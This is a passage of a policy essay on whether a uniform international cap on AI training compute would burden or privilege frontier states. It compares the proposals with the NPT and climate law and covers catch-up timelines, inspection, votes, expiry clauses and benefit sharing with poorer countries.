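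The agency would carry out its own research on powerful systems. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023) go further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, suggesting that one international body should be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other advanced AI development and share the benefits.

The privilege would then belong in substance to the consortium rather than to any single state. How equal this was in practice would depend on the consortium's membership, voting rules and staff. If most of the engineers were American and the computers were in Texas, the United States would learn a lot that Kenya wouldn't, even if each had one vote. Control would also be more valuable than under a complete ban, because the members would be directing the world's only frontier project.

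### Keeping AI from rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes that governments combine deterrence, competition and non-proliferation, but it contains no treaty text. Great powers would deter each other from seizing AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt, for example with cyberattacks on data centres. They would also keep using AI to strengthen their economies and armies.

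The non-proliferation part is meant to keep rogue actors, especially terrorists, from getting dangerous AI. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track material for nuclear bombs, protect the parameters of powerful models from theft, and require safeguards against misuse.

Great powers would thus keep capabilities that they denied to others, and the governments that control chip exports would decide whom to refuse. This plan resembles the NPT as Coe and Vaynman explain it, with strong states colluding to stop a dangerous technology from spreading, but it has no counterpart to Article VI. Its fairness depends on how broadly governments interpret the word "rogue". Brazil would lose nothing if chip exporters refused only terrorists, who have no claim to equal treatment, but it would lose a good deal if exporters began to treat every state outside their alliances as a risk.

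### The five questions applied to the proposals

| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield's chip agreement | Miotti's compute cap | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses freedom? | At first mainly the United States and China, where companies train above the limit | States that want advanced chips, and companies in supplier states | States with models above the limit | Actors that chip exporters judge dangerous |
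| Do capable states keep a permission others lack? | Not for new training, but their companies keep existing models | No, unless the allied project takes over frontier training | No, unless the treaty exempts a consortium | Yes |
| Who pays, and who admits inspectors? | Council members pay; all parties admit inspectors | Compliant states accept monitoring, suppliers included | All declare their chips; the rest awaits negotiation | Mainly chip makers and buyers, through tracking |
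| Who controls the rules? | The United States and China, each with a veto | Mostly the chip-supplying states | Unsettled | Each exporting government |
| Can a state change category, and does the difference end? | Any state can join, but a council seat is a matter for negotiation | Yes, by meeting the standards | The cap has no categories | Only if exporters change their minds |
| Pattern | Equal limit, privileged control | Open category, privileged control | Heaviest loss for capable states, control undecided | Privilege in substance and control |

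A uniform limit can still favour some states in practice. But none of these proposals sets earlier deadlines for capable states, as the Montreal Protocol does, or requires them to pay for other countries' measures, as climate law does. Calls for such duties have come from developing countries, mostly from outside government.

### Demands for differentiated responsibilities

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 member states, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Two months earlier, the Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of civil society groups, had asked the meeting to recognise common but differentiated responsibilities as a "ground norm" of AI governance. Its submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), bases the demand on solidarity and on harm that the digital economy has done to poorer countries.

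Just before the meeting, the forum and a second network, the Global South Alliance, repeated the demand in a joint statement that CIPESA (2026), an African digital-policy organisation, published in full. The two networks argue that poorer countries supply cheap labour, minerals, energy and water for AI while a few American and Chinese companies collect the gains. They also blame trade, tax and patent rules for moving wealth from South to North. In return, they want global commitments to pay for locally led AI infrastructure and models in developing countries.

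In climate terms, this is mainly an argument from past contribution, with some appeal to development needs. But the principle also includes a common duty, and the two AI texts are clearer about what rich countries owe than about what everyone must do. The forum calls for binding standards and a precautionary approach to AI development, and the joint statement calls for a moratorium on uses such as social scoring and autonomous weapons. Neither proposes a limit on training compute. An agreement like this might require the United States and China to pay a great deal and still let them train any model they wanted.

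Governments have asked for less. At the Dialogue, the Group of 77 (2026), a large bloc of developing countries, joined China in asking for technology transfer, more training and research capacity, and "innovative voluntary financing options", but didn't mention climate law's principle of differentiated responsibilities. Voluntary finance is far weaker than the Paris Agreement's rule that developed countries "shall provide" money. The bloc may have avoided the principle because China, which produces frontier AI, would be among the states with greater obligations.

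The bloc was firmer about control, saying that AI governance would fail if the technological leaders shaped it alone. The *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, likewise rejected decisions by "a handful of large economies alone". The two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose would face this objection, even from states with no plans to train a frontier model.

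*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the UN's consultations before the meeting, while most other groups put safety first. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the meeting's co-chairs also saw growing agreement that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop and govern AI. Many governments seem to want more AI before they want to restrain it, which would make them wary of any low limit on training.

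### An equal right to develop AI

China emphasises equality more than differentiated duties. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) summarises China's official position as global collaboration that gives all countries equal rights and opportunities, and contrasts this with an American policy of deregulation to preserve dominance. Lean writes for the Third World Network, the advocacy group that also reports on climate talks.

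The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) develops the idea at length. The conference is a Chinese-led organisation. Its report isn't a government document, but its authors include researchers at Chinese state institutions. The report calls for safeguarding "the rights of all countries to equally develop and utilize AI", and it criticises export controls and "technological blockades". As evidence of inequality, it says AI chips cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much, relative to income, as they cost rich countries.

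Every state is already free to develop AI, so the complaint about export controls makes sense only if the right to develop it is also a claim on other states, one that gives countries with chips some duty to sell them. Article IV of the NPT contains the same ambiguity, as the dispute over Iranian enrichment shows. A treaty that affirmed an equal right to develop AI without defining its limits would invite a similar dispute over large training runs.

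The World Internet Conference paper doesn't treat the right as unlimited, since it also proposes joint monitoring of frontier models and an international mechanism that could suspend hazardous research. Equal rights are therefore compatible with a uniform limit on training, but less compatible with a veto held only by China and the United States. China has accepted that kind of inequality before, as a permanent member of the Security Council.

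The language is also useful to Beijing because it turns China's grievance over American chips into a cause that poorer countries can share, without committing China to pay for anyone else's AI. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which works to secure supplies of chips and minerals and had 24 signatories after its June summit.

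### Chip licences and summit talks

American chip rules already divide states by capability and alliance, and the states they restrict have never agreed to them. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. A rule issued in January 2025 would have sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies would have faced few restrictions, most other countries would have faced caps on sales, and rivals such as China and Russia would have faced a near-ban. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before most of it took effect.

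The controls now cover the use of chips as well as their sale. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Until then, Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. Unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely.

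A data centre in Malaysia, for example, may now need American permission because of the customers it serves. In one respect the licensing rules are harsher than the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would let even non-parties rent monitored chips inside member states. The draft would also hold American companies to the same training limit, while the licensing rules let them train models of any size. Among the arrangements discussed here, current American policy is the clearest case of privilege, in both substance and control.

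The United States and China have also started to discuss AI directly. Axios reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that, after a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

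The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), notes that no written statement included this agreement. None of the announcements limits what either country may train.

Other governments are not part of these talks and, for now, have little leverage over them. The non-aligned states obtained Article VI in 1968 because the superpowers needed their signatures, whereas a channel for AI incidents needs only two governments. Other states would gain leverage if Washington and Beijing wanted limits that bound everyone, but most would still have less to bargain with than in 1968, because they can't build frontier models without imported chips. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are in a stronger position,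 since the chip controls in all these schemes depend on their cooperation.

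## Who gains when every state faces the same limit on AI training?

The draft treaties that cap training compute set the same limit for every party. But states would join from very different positions, and the limit could burden frontier states or privilege them.

The limit can be seen as a burden on frontier states because only they have to stop anything. Their companies give up the next generation of models and the profits they expected from it, while a state that has never trained a large model carries on as before. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would cede the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

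The limit arguably privileges frontier states. They already have the best models, most of the chips and the most experienced engineers, and the limit bars other states from training models as capable. On this view, it is a form of grandfathering, much like Kyoto's 1990 baseline, which gave heavy polluters larger allowances.

Both cases rest on premises that are only partly true. A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would restrict more than the frontier states. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above that level by mid-2025. Their figures for chip speed and price also imply that 1,000 H100s, costing about $31 million, could finish a training run of that size in twelve days. A government of moderate means could afford that, so the limit would take away a realistic option from states far behind the frontier.

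Frontier states also do not keep everything for themselves. Many of the models above the limit are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, so Brazil would keep them just as the United States would. Frontier states' chips will age too, though Scher and colleagues would let factories replace them. The lasting advantage is in unpublished models, the chips to run them on a large scale, and know-how. The claim that nobody may catch up depends on how training methods change.

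### An illustrative example

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and lets every state keep the models it already has. The three states below are imaginary.

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model so far | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | None |
| Largest new run allowed | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
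| Fall in permitted scale | 500-fold | Fourfold | None in practice |
| What it loses | Its next models, and much of the use of its training clusters | The chance to catch up with A by scaling up | The freedom to pass the limit later |
| What it keeps | The best model, the most chips, the most skilled engineers | A good model and some skills | The freedom to train up to the limit |

These figures are close to real ones. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts this year's frontier runs at about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post, speculates that Anthropic used about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for its Mythos model. State B's model matches DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

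State A loses by far the most permitted scale, yet the day after signing it still has by far the best model. Whether A looks burdened or privileged therefore depends on whether we compare what each state must stop doing or what each state has left. The ratio of 500 overstates A's lead, though, because each further step in capability tends to take several times more compute.

### How the gap ages

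The limit counts calculations, and better methods let developers get more from each one. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor *g* every year, a run at the limit matches A's old model after *t* years, where

10<sup>24</sup> × *g*<sup>*t*</sup> = 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so *t* = ln 500 / ln *g*

With a threefold fall each year, *t* is about 5.7 years. A run at the limit would match B's old model after about 1.3 years. After 5.7 years, neither old model gives its owner an advantage over what C is allowed to build, provided C has learned the better methods and can get the chips.

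The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of language models released between 2012 and 2023. Most newer estimates for training are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how fast the compute requirement falls for a level of capability that has already been reached, which is what matters to C. For models from 2023 to 2025, it finds a fall of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how one combines the data. Its forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

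Ho has also revised his own estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), his best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. The newest estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is lower, equivalent to 2.5-fold a year, but it mostly reflects the falling compute needed to run a model, so it is weaker evidence about training.

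| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Years until a permitted run matches A's old model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli | 6.8 |
| 3-fold | The example | 5.7 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 2.7 |
| 20-fold | MIRI, expected rate | 2.1 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, top of measured range | 1.5 |

All these estimates rest on thin data. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and roughly matched it with a fifth of the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that this comparison would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 240 million, in a year.

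Progress might also slow under a limit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two changes in method could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more in larger training runs. If so, developers got much of the measured gain by scaling up, which a limit would forbid, and catching up would take longer than the table suggests.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, works in the other direction. The small model reaches similar performance with far less training compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early case that kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. C could distil A's old model if A's companies sold access to it. They could also refuse, so A would have some control over how fast C caught up.

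Threefold a year therefore looks like a cautious assumption. Without further restrictions, A's retained lead would more likely last a few years than a few decades.

### What a research ban does to the gap

The progress that lets C catch up also defeats the purpose of the limit. In the example, every state could train a model as capable as A's old one after 5.7 years, and A and others could train better ones soon afterwards. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that a compute limit alone won't pause AI development, because data and algorithms keep improving.

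Scher and colleagues would also ban research that would greatly improve general-purpose training or produce better AI chips. They worry that steady progress would eventually make dangerous AI possible on ordinary consumer computers, and that sudden jumps would come without warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed for training about sevenfold. Developers might also find an approach that hardly needs specialised chips.

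If the ban works completely, *g* equals 1, its logarithm is zero, and C never catches up. The same would happen if governments lowered the limit each year to cancel out better methods. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, says they would have to lower it if it became possible to train dangerous models below it. So a treaty that achieves its safety aim also preserves A's lead for as long as the treaty lasts, which Scher and colleagues say could be decades.

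The ban would restrict A more than C, because A has more researchers. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the relevant skills, and they would have inspectors interview these people. But the draft also forbids anyone to teach or publish prohibited research, so C's engineers couldn't learn what A's already know. The draft requires a list of approved training methods for runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. This list could narrow the difference if it included A's best methods and every state could read it, though A's companies would probably object to sharing them.

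The lead could outlast the treaty as well. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for raising the limit. When the limit rose, A would restart with its data centres and engineers in place, while C would have to build. The fastest planned construction of a very large data centre takes a year, according to the figures Finke uses. Finke would also let a party withdraw on four months' notice, so that the signatories could stay ahead of an outside state that suddenly acquired enough chips.

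Without a research ban, the limit on training is mainly a burden on A, and that burden fades over time. Adding the ban keeps every state roughly where it was when the treaty was signed. This makes the privilege argument much stronger, although the ban exists for a good reason.

### Licences for frontier states

Suppose instead that the treaty licenses A to keep training above the limit and refuses B and C. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* fits a line through twelve leading models since 2012 and finds that the largest runs grew about 3.5-fold a year. If A continued at that rate, its largest run after 5.7 years would use about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. By then C would have matched A's old model, but A's new model would have used 600,000 times the training compute C was allowed.

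A would probably run short of money or electricity before it got that far. But at any rate of growth, the gap in permitted scale would widen, whereas under the uniform limit the gap is zero from the first day. This variant follows the NPT's pattern, with the added disadvantage that the privileged state's capability keeps rising.

The licensing test would matter most to B. If only states that had passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the date of signature qualified, B would be in India's position under the NPT, capable but too late to qualify. If any state could qualify by meeting a safety standard, B could too, and the treaty's defenders could defend it on principle. C would still need the chips and the engineers, so it might not be able to qualify in practice.

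### Retiring or sharing the models

A treaty could instead make A and B retire every model above the limit, following the pattern of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A would then have no lead from models it had kept, but its customers in C would lose those models too. A hospital in C that used one of A's models to read scans would have to go back to something worse.

Deletion would also be nearly impossible to verify. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of a model's weights (its parameters) an unsolved problem. Training leaves many copies on many chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A could delete every copy and still have no way to prove it to C. An order to delete open-weight models would be hopeless, since thousands of people may have downloaded them.

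Sharing is easier to carry out. A could give the weights to B and C and keep using the model. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a few. But A's companies would lose a valuable secret, and nobody could recall the weights if the model later proved dangerous.

A is allowed to keep its models because they are considered safe enough to use. If they are, safety is a poor reason to withhold them from C. A can reply that some models are safe only behind safeguards that its companies operate, and that anyone with the weights could remove those safeguards. That is a fair reason to keep the weights and give C access through A's companies, but it doesn't justify giving C nothing.

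### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likens AI to nuclear energy because both have civilian and military uses and no nation can govern either alone. It treats the NPT's bargain as a possible model. The comparison is useful for understanding the politics of unequal treatment, but it is misleading about what an AI treaty would control.

A state that wants a warhead needs uranium or plutonium and the plants to process it, which is why the NPT's inspectors track the material. By contrast, anyone who copies an AI model's weights has the whole model, so the privilege in the example could disappear overnight if someone stole or published A's model. C might welcome that, but the treaty's controls would then have to cover everyone able to run the model.

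AI capability also changes faster than states negotiate treaties. More than four years passed between the General Assembly's 1965 resolution and the NPT's entry into force. If the largest training runs grow 3.5-fold a year, they grow about 150-fold in four years. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, so a cut-off date like the NPT's could include or exclude China depending on whether the talks ran late. Any list of frontier states would go out of date sooner than the climate convention's annexes did.

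Governments own nuclear warheads, whereas companies own frontier models and sell their services abroad. Barnett expects those companies to lobby against restraint, as they already do against regulation. They also control much of the evidence a government would need to set a limit. METR, an independent evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers.

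The largest difference between the nuclear and AI cases is the civilian value of what is restricted. The NPT could separate bombs from power stations, at least roughly, and Article IV left the power stations open to everyone. A frontier model that finds weaknesses in a bank's software can also help repair them, write other software and assist doctors. Sweden lost little of civilian use when it gave up the bomb, but C might lose a good deal by accepting a permanent limit on training. A's retained model would also earn money, whereas France has to pay to maintain its warheads. Grandfathering is therefore worth more for AI than for nuclear weapons, and C has a better reason to complain about it.

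### When any state's training endangers all

The example so far counts only what states own and may do, but proponents of these limits believe that frontier training endangers everyone, including people in states that never train a model. Finke assumes that the main risks fall on all of humanity, and Scher and colleagues write that anyone building superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone.

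If they are right, C already carries a burden without any treaty. Its people share the risk from A's training but receive few of the profits and have no say in the decision. C then resembles a low-lying island state under climate law, which emitted almost nothing and gains most when large emitters stop. The uniform limit would relieve C's people of that risk, and part of what A gives up is the freedom to endanger others, so the limit looks much more like a justified burden on A.

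The same reasoning supports binding C too, even though C has done no harm yet, because its future training would endanger A. In climate law, poorer states could argue that they needed room to emit because a little more carbon dioxide from a country like Malawi makes almost no difference. C can't make that argument for a training run above the limit if a single dangerous model could cause a catastrophe.

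C's view of the limit depends largely on how great its government thinks the danger is. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the risk of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent, but that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to accept a halt. A government that expects no catastrophe would see the limit only as a ban on catching up. It could reasonably suspect that A began to worry about the danger only once it was ahead.

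Even a government that accepts that the danger is real can object to the terms. The danger is a reason to stop new training above the limit, but not a reason for A's companies to own the best remaining models or for A to have a veto over the rules.

A's old models may also be part of the danger. Scher and colleagues allowed existing models to keep running because, as of August 2025, these didn't obviously seem able to speed up AI research by much. That assumption now looks weaker. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes some 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, but even at the middle of that range, a state could use its retained models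 to work around the limit. Inspectors would therefore have to watch how A uses its old models as well as what it trains.

A shared danger gives C some bargaining power. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the strongest argument for involving more states in AI governance may be that a regime has to be global to work. If a single state outside the treaty could train a catastrophic model, A needs C's signature even though C has no model today, and C can ask for something in return.

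## What would states without frontier AI get in return?

In treaty talks, states without frontier AI would offer not to train dangerous models later. The non-nuclear-weapon states made a similar offer in 1968. They received the disarmament commitment in Article VI in exchange, and have complained about the terms ever since.

### A second Article VI

Miotti's 2023 draft applies Article VI's promise of good-faith negotiations to an AI arms race, but leaves out the phrase "at an early date" and any mention of disarmament. Omitting disarmament matters little, because frontier states would already have given up their largest models by joining.

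The clause therefore matters mainly for competition the limit doesn't cover, such as a race between military AI systems trained with less than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. There it would have the same faults as the original, because it is a duty of conduct with no deadline, and two rivals could each claim to be willing and blame the other. The draft also lets parties settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, so a state in the Marshall Islands' position would have no guaranteed way to take its case to court.

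A bigger problem is that the draft offers only good-faith promises on nearly everything poorer states would want in return. The parties would negotiate in good faith on admitting independent evaluators and creating an enforcement agency, and would "collaborate in good-faith" on distributing AI's benefits globally. The ban on training, by contrast, applies from the start. Kenya would immediately give up its option to train frontier AI, then wait to see whether the talks about benefits produced anything. Roughly the same thing happened to Sweden under the NPT. The main difference is that the United States would also give up a great deal immediately under the AI treaty.

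### Dates and lapse clauses

One remedy is a duty to achieve a specific result by a deadline. This works best where frontier states control the result, as with paying into a fund or opening a data centre to inspectors. Russia and the United States missed the final deadline for destroying their chemical weapons by years, but the deadline made their delay clear to everyone.

Poorer states might want a date for lifting the limit on training, so that they aren't held back forever. But lifting it safely depends on solving a research problem, and nobody can schedule that. A government that had promised to lift the limit in 2032 would be under pressure to accept weak evidence of safety in 2031.

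A treaty could also release the other parties from their obligations if the frontier states defaulted on theirs. Article 4(7) of the climate convention suggests a similar link between what rich states deliver and what poorer ones do. In an AI treaty, such a clause might allow Brazil to train models above the limit if the United States stopped paying into the fund.

If one dangerous model could cause a catastrophe anywhere, this clause would punish an American default by raising the risk for Kenya too. It could also help a frontier state that wanted to leave the treaty. That state could default on purpose, wait for others to resume training, and then say that it had to keep up.

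The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which any party could end for all by giving notice, is a precedent. Japan, whose quota for large warships was three fifths of the American one, demanded parity and gave notice in December 1934. The treaty expired two years later, and the naval powers resumed building battleships without its limits.

Scher and colleagues fear the same sequence with AI, in which one country leaves the treaty to race towards superintelligence and others follow. To deter this, their draft would require a departing state to give twelve months' notice and, before it left, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Other states could still sabotage or even bomb its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

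A safer lapse clause would keep the training limit in force and suspend something that only the defaulting state values, such as its vote, its chip deliveries or its permission to run old frontier models on large clusters. The draft by Scher and colleagues comes close, because its Executive Council could require a violator to give up AI hardware. But the United States or China could veto a penalty against itself, so someone else would need the power to impose penalties.

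### Inspections and votes

Frontier states could also submit to inspection before anyone else does, reversing the NPT's order, but there is good reason to doubt that they would. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. When states renounced biological weapons in the 1970s, for example, they agreed to no inspections, and the major powers could rely on nuclear weapons instead. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defence once such defences began to look workable.

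Inspecting a capability may also make it useless. A cyber weapon works only while its target doesn't know about it, so a government that used AI to find weaknesses in foreign software would be unlikely to show the results to international inspectors.

The record on inspection is a little better than this suggests. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors visit missile sites under treaties of 1987 and 1991, which Scher and colleagues cite as precedents. But those inspectors counted existing missiles and reported to the rival superpower, not to third countries such as Kenya. The AI draft would similarly favor the leading powers, because its technical body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing unfiltered, while other parties would have no right to the same access. Early inspection of frontier states would reassure other states only if those states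 could read the findings.

Scher and colleagues' draft treats other states worst in its rules for amendments. An amendment would take effect as soon as the council's members agreed on it. The remaining parties could recommend changes, which the council could ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. Under the NPT, by contrast, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Under the AI draft, Brazil would have to accept a change it had never approved or leave the treaty and lose its chips.

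There are two reasonable objections to a wider vote. Most governments want more AI, so a simple majority might raise the limit too soon, and voting among 190 states is slow while AI develops quickly. Separate rules for tightening and loosening the limit could address both concerns. Tightening could stay quick, while loosening could require a majority of frontier states and a majority of the others, as the Montreal Protocol does for its schedules. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, finds that governing bodies commonly try to balance geography against geopolitical importance. A council of two reflects only geopolitical importance. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that institutions tend to mirror the distribution of power at their creation and lose acceptance as power shifts, which suggests that council seats should also come up for review.

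### A fixed term

The remaining option is to let the treaty expire unless its parties renew it, as the NPT would have done in 1995. Finke surveyed how eight sets of agreements end, including the NPT, the Paris Agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention and the START treaties on nuclear arsenals. None of them says that the whole agreement ends once it has achieved its purpose. Their terms mostly cover how a single state may leave. An AI treaty meant to last only until the technology is safe would need a condition for ending, and its drafters could not copy one from these agreements.

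Finke recommends a term of five years. During that time a new organisation would draw up the conditions for raising the limit. These would need the parties' approval and would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Finke admits that a fixed end has drawbacks. Companies that expected the treaty to lapse would spend the last years preparing to resume, and everyone with an interest in the decision would lobby governments at the same time. Renewal also needs agreement, so a single government that wanted to resume training could block it by rejecting both the proposed conditions and the extension. Finke therefore suggests that the consent of some signatories might be enough, but he doesn't say which. He assumes that China and the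 members of NATO would sign and that other states might not, which would give Portugal a say in renewal but not Brazil.

A renewal vote would probably give states without frontier AI less leverage than the non-nuclear-weapon states lost in 1995. Every state would have been free to build a bomb if the NPT had lapsed. If an AI treaty lapsed, the United States and China could restart frontier AI development within weeks, because they have the chips and the engineers, but Kenya couldn't use its new freedom. Its threat not to renew would carry weight only if the United States and China themselves feared a new race.

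An expiry date would help poorer states more if it applied to the privileges rather than the limit. The limit could continue indefinitely, while council seats, vetoes and permission to run old frontier models would lapse every five years unless the other parties renewed them. Poorer states could then press their demands without threatening to end the limit and risk a catastrophe. The United States and China would surely resist, but they could no longer present their refusal to share control as a safety measure.

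### When could the limit rise?

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty of unlimited duration. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, because nobody knows how hard it is to make superintelligent AI safe. Leaders could end a long halt early if the problem turned out easier than expected.

They suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

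- a research field with a record, over years, of solving problems in making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend;
- an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
- a cautious, globally monitored project to build advanced AI.

Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

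Finke graded several types of condition using his own qualitative judgement. His grades help show what is difficult about this list.

| Condition for raising the limit | Tracks the real danger | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Has a precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
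| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society have made enough progress | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Governments have the least experience with the conditions for lifting the limit that best track the danger. Each condition is also open to abuse. Companies would aim their research at passing the treaty's test, whether or not that made AI safer. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an incident. If the treaty required a global project with a particular state as a member, that state could hold up everyone else by staying out. An expert council might avoid some of this, but governments may not accept its judgement when their economies depend on it.

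Who decides whether the conditions for raising the limit have been met matters just as much to states without frontier AI. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would decide. Neither their list of conditions nor Finke's requires that other states have received anything first. The condition on concentration of power comes closest, but it is optional. Kenya could wait fifteen years for the limit to rise, only for American and Chinese companies to restart with the lead they had in 2026. A further condition could prevent that, such as requiring every region to have a working data centre and engineers trained in the approved methods before the limit rises.

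### Models, computing power or money

Besides Article VI, the NPT offered help with peaceful nuclear energy to states that renounced nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an AI version, which they call NPT+, in which a few states keep the technology, agree on norms for its use and compensate the others for going without. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) presents the idea as partly a response to the difficulty of verifying limits on AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues think NPT+ would probably create a stratified international system, even with generous compensation.

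Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, divide possible compensation into access to AI systems, resources for building them, and money.

Access to models is the easiest benefit to provide, and partly for that reason it may be worth the least. Companies already sell their models in most countries. Price is still an obstacle. Dennis and colleagues calculated in January 2025 that a year of ChatGPT at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of the average yearly income in low-income countries. But prices for a given level of performance have fallen quickly. A treaty that promises Kenya access to a model gives it nothing if Kenyans would be able to afford that model next year anyway.

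Computing power is scarcer. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposes public computing centres whose mandates include developing countries' needs, with development banks and donors sharing the cost. In 2024 a French commission proposed a "1% AI" mechanism to fund computing in poorer countries, and Belfield includes this among the things an international AI agency should promote. Such centres would still be useful under a training limit, since hospitals and ministries mostly need to run and adapt models.

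Permission to buy advanced chips should not count as compensation for a state such as Kenya, which can buy them today without signing anything. For such a state, a promise of chips for members is mostly a threat to cut off its access if it does not join.

Money is the most flexible of the three. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that the state hosting an AI company has no exclusive claim to the company's profits, because they also depend on workers, data and minerals from elsewhere. It lists treaties and internationally governed funds among the ways to share them. Under the Windfall Clause, a voluntary version proposed in 2019, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits.

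The size of the fund would depend heavily on the percentage of profit it received. If AI companies earned $300 billion a year in profit and a treaty took 2 per cent, the fund would receive $6 billion a year, or about $9 for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. Frontier governments could raise more through taxes and foreign aid, but Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target in 2023.

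A cheaper concession would be to let poorer states raise the money themselves. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, points out that countries with the chips and the AI companies can set the tax rates, and that the rest will fall behind unless new taxes apply to the use of AI. If Kenya could tax the AI services its people buy, wherever the chips are, it would depend less on other countries' generosity. A treaty could oblige frontier states not to retaliate against such taxes.

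The kind of treaty also affects how much there is to share. Under a uniform limit, companies would give up their next models and the profits from them, so the fund would be smaller. Under NPT+, the frontier states would keep developing AI, so the fund would grow, and so would the gap between them and other states.

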